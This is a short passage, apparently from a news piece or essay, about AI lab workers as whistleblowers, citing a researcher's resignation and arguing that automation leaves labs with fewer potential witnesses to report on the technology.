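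Staff can still tell the public what they have seen. An Anthropic researcher's resignation set off much of the debate about AI safety in September 2026, Huamani reported. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI regulation can't succeed unless workers are free to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else. Automation doesn't make their warnings less valuable, but a lab that needs 100 people instead of 5,000 will have fewer potential witnesses, and each will find it harder to stay anonymous.
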